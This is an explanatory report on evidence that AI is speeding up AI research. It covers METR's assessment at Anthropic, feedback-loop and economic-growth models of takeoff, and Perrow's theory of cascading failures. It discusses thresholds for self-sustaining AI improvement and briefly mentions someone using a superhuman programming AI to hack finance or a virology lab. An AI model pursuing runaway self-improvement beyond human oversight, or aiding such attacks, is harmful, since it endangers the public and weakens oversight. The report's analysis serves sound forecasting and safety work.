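A few companies hold much of the evidence that the growth models lack, and outsiders had seen little of it until 2026. In August of that year, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the AI evaluation non-profit METR access to its internal research data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

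### METR's assessment at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the project, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

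The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR settled on a factor of about two but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

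METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" there.

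Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down a job offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

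### Other explanations for the faster scores

Anthropic's scores might also have sped up because of a single new training method. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts still running in November 2026, points out that OpenAI's scores then began to rise about twice as fast, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. On this reading, each company has had one speed-up from reasoning training, and Anthropic's came later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives this reading some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

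dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that it also fits a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The data does not fit a jump with no later speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that one could still defend this simpler explanation from the public models alone, but not after seeing the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models.

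A new training method or a larger model should produce a higher score or a faster but steady rate of improvement, while a strengthening feedback loop should make the rate itself keep rising. One year of scattered scores is too short a record to show which is happening, so METR's case for AI as the main cause rests largely on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The result surprised some well-informed forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI acceleration, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

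### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safety measures as its models improve, sets a warning level for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress reaches this level if the company sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

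In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought that they might already have crossed the warning threshold.

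In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, had concluded from the public report that Anthropic was already past the threshold.

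Progress could double in speed and then stay at that speed, which would satisfy Anthropic's definition without being self-sustaining acceleration.

### How much of the work AI does

AI's share of the code at Anthropic has grown much faster than the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the other 74% took as long as before, automating that 26% could make the whole at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up must come partly from work that people and AI do together.

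OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how much the agents worked, and is weak evidence of how much useful research they produced. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

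In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) examined where agents did well and badly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Some researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

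### Longer tasks, but weaker judgement

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when an AI can complete it with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

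The same study for METR also tested work that requires judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgement is harder to train than coding because it may take months to find out, for example, whether a research direction was the right choice.

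Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the coding results exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. He estimated time horizons from benchmark scores, requiring 80% success instead of 50%, and compared them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours. The internal horizons were only about twelve minutes at OpenAI, a 133-fold gap, and nine minutes at Google, a 177-fold gap. When he compared the same models in both settings, the gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold.

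The twelve-minute horizon depends heavily on the 80% success threshold. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of tasks that last two to four hours, so a 50% threshold would give a far longer horizon. Some real requests may also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If these make up a fifth of the total, even a perfect researcher could not score above 80%. Naam's comparison is better evidence that AI is unreliable on everyday research than that it cannot do tasks longer than twelve minutes. But unreliability also slows a laboratory down, because people have to check the work and fix the failures.

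### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In their September calibration, Cunningham and colleagues trace how a gain in AI capability leads to further gains. A more capable model adds to research effort, which produces more efficient software, which makes the next model more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if one pass through this feedback loop turns a one-point gain on the Epoch index into a further gain of more than one point.

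The last two steps can be estimated from past progress. Together they add about 6.5 index points each time research effort is multiplied by about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural log scale. For the loop to return a full point, each point of capability must therefore add at least 1/6.5 of a unit (0.154, or roughly 15%) to research effort.

For the first step, the calibration uses reports of how much AI helps engineers. Since the launch of coding agents, the reported uplift had reached fourfold while the index rose by 16 points. That is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087), well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

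A loop of this strength can still speed up progress substantially. At 0.087 a point, a gain of one point from an outside source, such as more chips, leads to another 0.56 points after one trip round the loop, then 0.32, and so on. The total, including the original point, approaches 2.3 points. If these numbers stayed constant, the loop would eventually make progress a little more than twice as fast as outside inputs alone could, without running away. METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled in speed is therefore compatible with a feedback loop below the threshold.

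The 9% is an average over the whole period since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues think the present figure is higher. Surveys and benchmarks suggest that AI has become more useful for finding improvements to algorithms, whereas earlier systems mostly helped write code. If, for example, the uplift had risen from twofold to fourfold over just the last four points, the current return would be about 17% a point, which is above the threshold.

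On the other hand, the calculation treats a fourfold uplift for engineers as a fourfold increase in research effort, although research also needs chips for experiments. If labour and experiments contributed equally, total effort would have only doubled, and the return would be about 4% a point. The fourfold figure also comes from users' own reports, which may be inaccurate.

### How much faster researchers work

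Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. AI capability depends on training compute and software. If compute has not grown faster than before, software must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so this speedup requires roughly four to nine times as much labour, the square of the increase in speed. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the present requirement to perhaps tenfold. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

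Cotra then considers what happens if this speedup compounds. Better AI would help researchers build still better AI sooner, and a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it is hard to defend if labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes. With chips fixed, that assumption halves Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of the returns to research effort to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the threshold of 1. Progress could still accelerate for some time while AI takes over tasks that people do now and companies keep buying chips. But that acceleration would fade once AI had taken over all the work, unless the true returns are higher or experiments matter less than Cotra assumes.

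The twelvefold figure does not settle the matter either. At the pace METR measured, and on the slope dprkay reads from the chart, Anthropic's scores rise by about 29 points a year. If the whole twelvefold uplift came over those 29 points, the return was about 9% per point, the same as in the September calibration. If it came over only 16 points, the return was just above 15% per point. Choosing between these estimates would require knowing how the uplift changed from one model to the next.

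People are also poor judges of their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved much since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still misjudge their speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the report had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

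Measuring how much code people produce avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Suppose that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the value of research depends equally on code and other work. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, the square root of eight. The estimate changes little if code and other work are somewhat more or less substitutable, because researchers shift their time towards whichever adds more value. If extra code were useless without an equal increase in other work, researchers would have no reason to write eight times as much code, because they could at most double their other work.

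This estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a comparable task. If Anthropic's new code is 1.8 times as wordy, useful output has risen only about 4.4-fold and a researcher's productivity about 2.1-fold. If half of that useful output is work that nobody would have bothered to do before, such as extra charts or minor tools, the productivity gain drops to about 1.5-fold. Help from AI with planning, reading or analysing results would raise it. A tenfold or twelvefold uplift would require AI to speed up much besides coding, or to have improved greatly between the spring and October.

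### What would show that the threshold had been crossed

Another year of improvement at twice the old pace would be weak evidence that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since a new training method or a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could also produce it. Stronger evidence would require the pace to rise with each generation of models, from twice the old pace to three times and then four, by more than growth in chips and staff could explain. The effect of chips is especially hard to rule out because companies are still buying them quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but the compute was still growing.

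The more direct test is whether each new index point adds more than 15% to research effort. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and the previous model to others, then compare how many useful improvements each group finds with the same chips. Repeating this for several successive models would show whether the return is rising, which a single average since 2025 cannot show. The 15% threshold would also need recalculating if ideas become harder to find, because the same research effort would then yield fewer than 6.5 points and AI would have to contribute more.

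Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. That share would be more informative than the share of code AI writes, which is already above 80% at Anthropic and has little room to rise. The case for a self-sustaining loop would be strong if AI began to supply most of the ideas behind better training methods, while the time between models shortened and the gains per model did not shrink. It would be stronger still if the gains appeared at several developers and in work that no program can check, since faster progress on checkable tasks alone could leave most of the economy changing no faster than before.

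## Economic feedback and bottlenecks: whether faster AI means faster growth

An AI laboratory can double the pace at which its models improve without much change in the wider economy. For economic growth to speed up too, companies have to use the better AI to produce more, and some of the proceeds have to pay for chips, data, power stations and factories that make the next AI better or cheaper. These feedback loops could supply the chips that a software-only acceleration would lack.

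### Loops that run through money

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three channels through which a gain in AI can lead to further gains. In the core loop, the one in their September calibration, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better software faster. An indirect economic channel needs no new software. More capable AI raises output, which pays for training chips and generates data, and both make the next model more capable. In a direct economic channel, the extra output buys chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up software research. The strength of each channel is the product of the elasticities along its path, and AI progress sustains its own acceleration when the three strengths add up to more than 1.

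In the September calibration, the core loop returned about 0.56 of a point for each point of capability, so the economic channels would have to supply the other 0.44. They currently supply far less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the channel through training chips had a strength of 0.44, that growth in chips would by itself make the world economy grow by about 70% a year. Actual growth is about 3%, and even if AI chips were responsible for all of it, the channel's strength would be under 0.03. That strength could rise a great deal as companies use AI more.

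The loop is tighter inside a single company. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in their model can also mean one AI developer's revenue, and that in this sense the loop is clearly already running. A better model attracts customers, and the developer uses their payments to buy more chips. One developer's orders barely affect the price of chips. But when all developers order more at once, the price rises because chip factories can't expand quickly, so some of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more chips. Developers also raise money from investors who expect future revenue, which lets them buy chips years ahead of sales. This investment speeds up the loop, but could also lead to a sudden stop if sales disappoint.

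Even so, the economic feedback loop is slower than the software one, because a company has to sell the AI's work, order chips and wait for buildings and power connections. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic channels out of their calibration partly because of this delay.

The slower loops may nevertheless be the stronger ones. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, but their order makes sense because better software requires new ideas, which become harder to find, whereas a company can double its chip output by building a second, identical factory. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of what would happen if machines could do essentially all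 work. Automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically in every version of the theory they consider. Automating research as well would speed this up, but automating research alone might not be enough.

### How weak loops combine

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat all these loops as one network. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software might help engineers design chips, and better chips speed up work on AI software. Higher output also pays for more research. But new ideas get harder to find, which works against both effects. If the loops together outweigh that difficulty, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

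Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% increase in the level of software raises its yearly improvement by only 0.6%, and that the same is true of chips. Alone, each would grow at a falling percentage rate. Now suppose that a 1% increase in software also raises the yearly improvement in chips by 0.5%, and vice versa. If both levels rise by 1%, both yearly improvements rise by 1.1%. That is more than the levels rose, so the percentage growth rate goes up.

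| Effect of software on chips | Effect of chips on software | Combined strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.6 | Growth fades |
| 0.5 | None | 0.6 | Growth fades |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Growth fades, more slowly |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Growth accelerates |

The combined strength is the dominant eigenvalue of the grid of effects. It measures how strongly the network feeds on itself once its parts are growing in step, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. Help in one direction isn't enough. If software speeds up chips but chips do nothing for software, progress in software still fades, and so does the help it gives. When two loops are each below 1, the product of their effects on each other must exceed the product of their shortfalls from 1. Here the effects multiply to 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and the shortfalls to 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4), so growth accelerates.

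Crossing the threshold might look unremarkable at first. At a combined strength of 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so the doubling time halves after ten doublings.

Davidson and colleagues find a much faster outcome in a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. So little automation elsewhere may be enough because many estimates already put a fully automated software loop close to the threshold. The six-year result assumes full automation of software research, which Anthropic was still far from achieving in August. Ord's objection to singularities is also especially strong here, because a loop that includes chip manufacturing has a long minimum generation time.

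They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Economists who expect modest growth doubt that AI will do this fast enough.

### Weak links

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that all of these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%.

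Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that AI may well raise the growth rate, but that "weak links", essential tasks that stay slow while others speed up, will delay the increase. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. The slow task can also be organisational, such as changing how a hospital or ministry works, and this kind of delay is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a gradual transition.

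Suppose an economy has 100 equally productive workers, of whom 5 write software and 95 do everything else, and every product needs software and other work in fixed proportions. AI then makes software free. If the 5 programmers move to other work, 100 people now do what 95 did before, and output rises by about 5%. If they cannot move, output does not rise, because extra software is useless without more of the other work.

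The gain is larger if software can partly replace other things, as when a video call replaces a flight. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which is zero when nothing can replace anything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that if tasks that account for a share *s* of spending become free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If the workers and machines that used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). For a sector with 5% of spending, the gains are as follows.

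| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if freed workers stay idle | Gain if they move to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 67% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or more, no task is essential, so enough free software could make up for a shortage of food or housing. Jones and Tonetti therefore think the true value must be below 1, and they use 0.3. In their model, a machine can completely replace a person at a given task, but one task cannot completely replace another.

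Automating even a large sector then has a modest effect on output. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so free software would add 2% to output at an elasticity of 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider the case where cognitive work, which they put at one-third of GDP, becomes free. Output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and more than triple at 0.75. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can estimate only from past technologies.

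These are one-off gains. A rise of a fifth spread over ten years adds less than two percentage points a year to growth, whereas even a slow takeoff requires growth of 19% a year. Growth keeps speeding up only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti build on work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who showed in 2017 that bottlenecks can restrain growth, but that growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

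The last few tasks to be automated matter most for growth. Suppose that machines do 95% of tasks at no cost and people do the other 5%, such as running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its original level. After that, it grows only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do. If machines take over those tasks too, this limit on growth disappears.

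### How fast the last tasks might go

Jones and Tonetti estimate from historical data that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. They also estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines took over and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum difference falls to 0.1 points a year.

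They then project two scenarios. In the first, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole, and growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. At 10% a year, income doubles about every seven years, which is far short of a slow takeoff.

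In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Bayesian Investor reports a fastest case of 13% growth by 2040, slightly above the figure in the March draft, but expects at least 30%.

Both sides accept that full automation could make growth explode, and that permanently essential human tasks would prevent it. They disagree about how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated. Past automation may be a poor guide, because each earlier machine did only a few things and engineers had to design new ones for other tasks. An AI that could do any job done on a computer might take over thousands of tasks within a few years. That argument is weaker for physical work, and weaker still for work that people want a human to do, such as teaching small children. The size of this last category will matter greatly if AI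 automates the rest, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

### Fast in coding, slow elsewhere

Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in a narrow set of tasks while most of the economy lags behind. Their model separates narrow capabilities, which help AI improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The core feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones, so AI could improve quickly at coding and mathematics without becoming much better at running a building site or negotiating a contract.

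The effect on the wider economy depends on how much each improvement in AI software adds to broad capabilities. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.1, so software progress accelerates, but each 1% gain in software efficiency makes the next gain 0.2% less useful for broad work. The strength for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below the threshold for acceleration. Software improves at a rising rate while progress in broad capabilities slows. This might happen if work outside computing requires data that better software can't supply.

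Research fields could diverge in the same way. Benjamin Jones (2025) applies his model of research bottlenecks to fields ranging from software design to cancer treatment. A new drug still has to go through trials in patients, however quickly AI proposes it.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad is a simplification. Most companies use software, and skills that AI learns from checkable problems may carry over to others. Fast progress on checkable work would therefore affect the whole economy to some extent, though very unevenly. Under the weak-link formula, that effect stays small as long as the work AI does well accounts for a small share of spending.

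### Waiting for robots, chip plants and power

Some forecasters expect no takeoff until AI can also do physical work. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* compares three views on how fast physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robots would advance if AI automated all the intellectual work of science in 2028.

On the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting superhuman AI produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't enter this loop of self-improvement until machines have automated everything AI depends on, including the physical work. Progress is more gradual, and people see physical signs of it before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think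 automated science would speed up research modestly, or only maintain its present pace as ideas become harder to find.

The physical loop is powerful because machines could eventually make more machines without needing more workers. Doubling the number of machines does not double output today, because the number of workers stays the same, but it would if machines did all the work. Jones and Tonetti's model has an investment rate of 20% of output, machines and buildings worth two and a half years' output, and wear of 5% a year. An economy with those figures that ran entirely on machines would grow by 3% a year (0.20/2.5 − 0.05), no faster than the world economy does now. It would grow by 11% if the machines produced twice as much for their cost, and by 27% if they produced four times as much. Once the workforce no longer limits growth, growth depends on how much machines produce for their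 cost and how much of the output goes into making more of them.

Construction times also limit growth. If mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories could together double their capacity every two years, the economy would grow by 41% a year, more than twice the slow-takeoff threshold. But it would not double in one year unless the machines also built new capacity faster.

Electricity could become a bottleneck well before machines can do all that. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the stock of AI chips would increase almost 400-fold in five years. If the power needed per unit of computing stayed the same, an industry that started with 0.25% of the world's electricity would then need nearly all of it. The trend could last that long only if chips became vastly more efficient, the power supply grew much larger, or both.

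Money may run short too. If AI investment starts at 1% of world output and grows by 50% a year while the economy grows by 3%, it reaches 10% of output in about six years. It can't exceed 100%, and long before that point, spending on chips would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, unless AI had begun to raise that rate. The present expansion can therefore continue for some years without faster economic growth, but not indefinitely.

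### What surveys and economic data show

So far, the investment half of the loop is much easier to see than the output half. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the Harvard economist Jason Furman of the US economy in the first half of 2025. Investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth. Furman added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and he guessed that extra growth in other sectors might have made up about half of what the boom added.

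The contribution looks even smaller after subtracting imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. Much of the equipment in American data centres comes from abroad, so the 2025 investment boom added more to demand than to GDP.

Companies that use AI report little effect yet. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% (less than 0.3% a year) over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity,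 and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), another survey of executives, found little evidence of an overall fall in jobs in the near term. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, smaller ones expected modest gains, and work was shifting from routine clerical roles to skilled technical ones.

According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, US output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain, was only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment. Part of the gap may reflect extra equipment per worker, including new data centres. One year of data is too little to establish a trend, but these figures don't suggest that AI is already making the economy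 as a whole much more productive.

This evidence suggests that the link from AI capability to economic output is still weak. It is a much weaker guide to the 2030s, because forecasts that later diverge enormously can look the same at first. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, the growth path that ends in an explosion only becomes distinguishable from the one that ends in stagnation after about 75 years. Their faster projection fits current data poorly, since it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the long-run US rate, but we can't tell from those data whether such a period might begin later.

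Executives who answer surveys about the future know their own firms, but most have no special knowledge of what AI laboratories will release in three years. AI researchers' forecasts are unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart.

Changes in what people spend money on could be more informative. If AI makes a service much cheaper and the service's share of total spending falls, the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and bottlenecks are restraining growth. If the share rises, cheap AI work is replacing other things and the gains could be much larger. For the physical loop, the time needed to build and power a data centre matters more than the sums companies announce. Cancelled projects could be an early sign that power, land or finance is running short, but only if the companies do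 not build elsewhere instead.

### When a weak link breaks

AI could be dangerous even if growth stays slow. Charles Jones warns that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also bring its dangers sooner, because damage to one essential link can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had much effect on GDP.

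In the weak-link formula, losing a sector's output can reduce total output much more than expanding that sector raises it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and no movement of workers, unlimited free output from a sector with 5% of spending raises total output by about 2%. If the sector's output instead falls by half, total output drops by about 8%, and if it falls by 90%, total output drops by about 65%.

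Those loss estimates hold only if people have time to find partial replacements. Over a few hours, very little can replace a failed payment network or power grid, so the elasticity of substitution during an outage is probably well below what economists estimate from decades of data. If no substitution is possible, losing 90% of an essential sector cuts total output by 90% for as long as the failure lasts.

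## Tight coupling: how failures spread through connected software

When an essential service fails, the economic loss depends partly on how far the failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A failure that spreads from one part of a system to another through their connections is called a cascade. Cascades don't require intelligent machines, and ordinary software has already caused several that the people in charge could not contain for hours.

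### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to his later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, four things went wrong at the plant. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced misleading readings, the operators responded as they had been trained to, and over half of the reactor core melted.

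Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and there are few spare resources or substitutes. Complexity lets small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling lets the effects spread before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone does their job well. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

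A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, and vice versa. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, engineers understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or delay a mistaken decision. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, many healthcare organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

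A system can be large, fast and highly connected without being tightly coupled. A national postal service reaches almost every address, but a closed sorting office delays only some letters. Email crosses the world in seconds, but if the receiving server is down, the sending server keeps the message and tries again later. Speed matters only relative to how long people need to respond. If a fault takes a day to reach the next system, staff who can repair it in an hour have enough time, but staff who need a week do not.

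### How far one failure spreads

A simple model shows why slack matters. If each failed service brings down *k* others on average, one initial fault brings down *k* services, those bring down *k*² more, and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total, including the initial fault, is 1/(1 − *k*). The same sum gives the total gain from an AI feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. When *k* is 1 or more, the model sets no limit, and the cascade can continue until no services are left to fail or someone stops it.

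The last column of the table assumes that the number of further failures averages *k* and follows a Poisson distribution, which statisticians use to model counts of independent chance events.

| Further failures per failure (*k*) | Average total failures | Faults that spread no further |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 22% |

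Cascades vary widely in size around these averages. At a *k* of 0.9, more than half of all faults bring down at most one other service, but rare large cascades raise the average to ten. Engineers can therefore learn little about the danger from everyday experience. They would see about two-fifths of faults stop immediately whether *k* was 0.9 or 0.99, although the average cascade is ten times as large at 0.99.

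Slack lowers *k*. For example, a service that keeps its own copy of some data can survive the loss of the database that supplied it. Reducing *k* from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the average size of a cascade.

The model assumes *k* stays fixed, but *k* often rises during a cascade because the surviving parts take over the failed ones' work. Suppose ten servers share a workload and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine run at 89%. If a second fails, the remaining eight run at 100%, and users may still notice nothing. A third failure would push the last seven to 114%, and all of them might fail.

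### Networks that depend on each other

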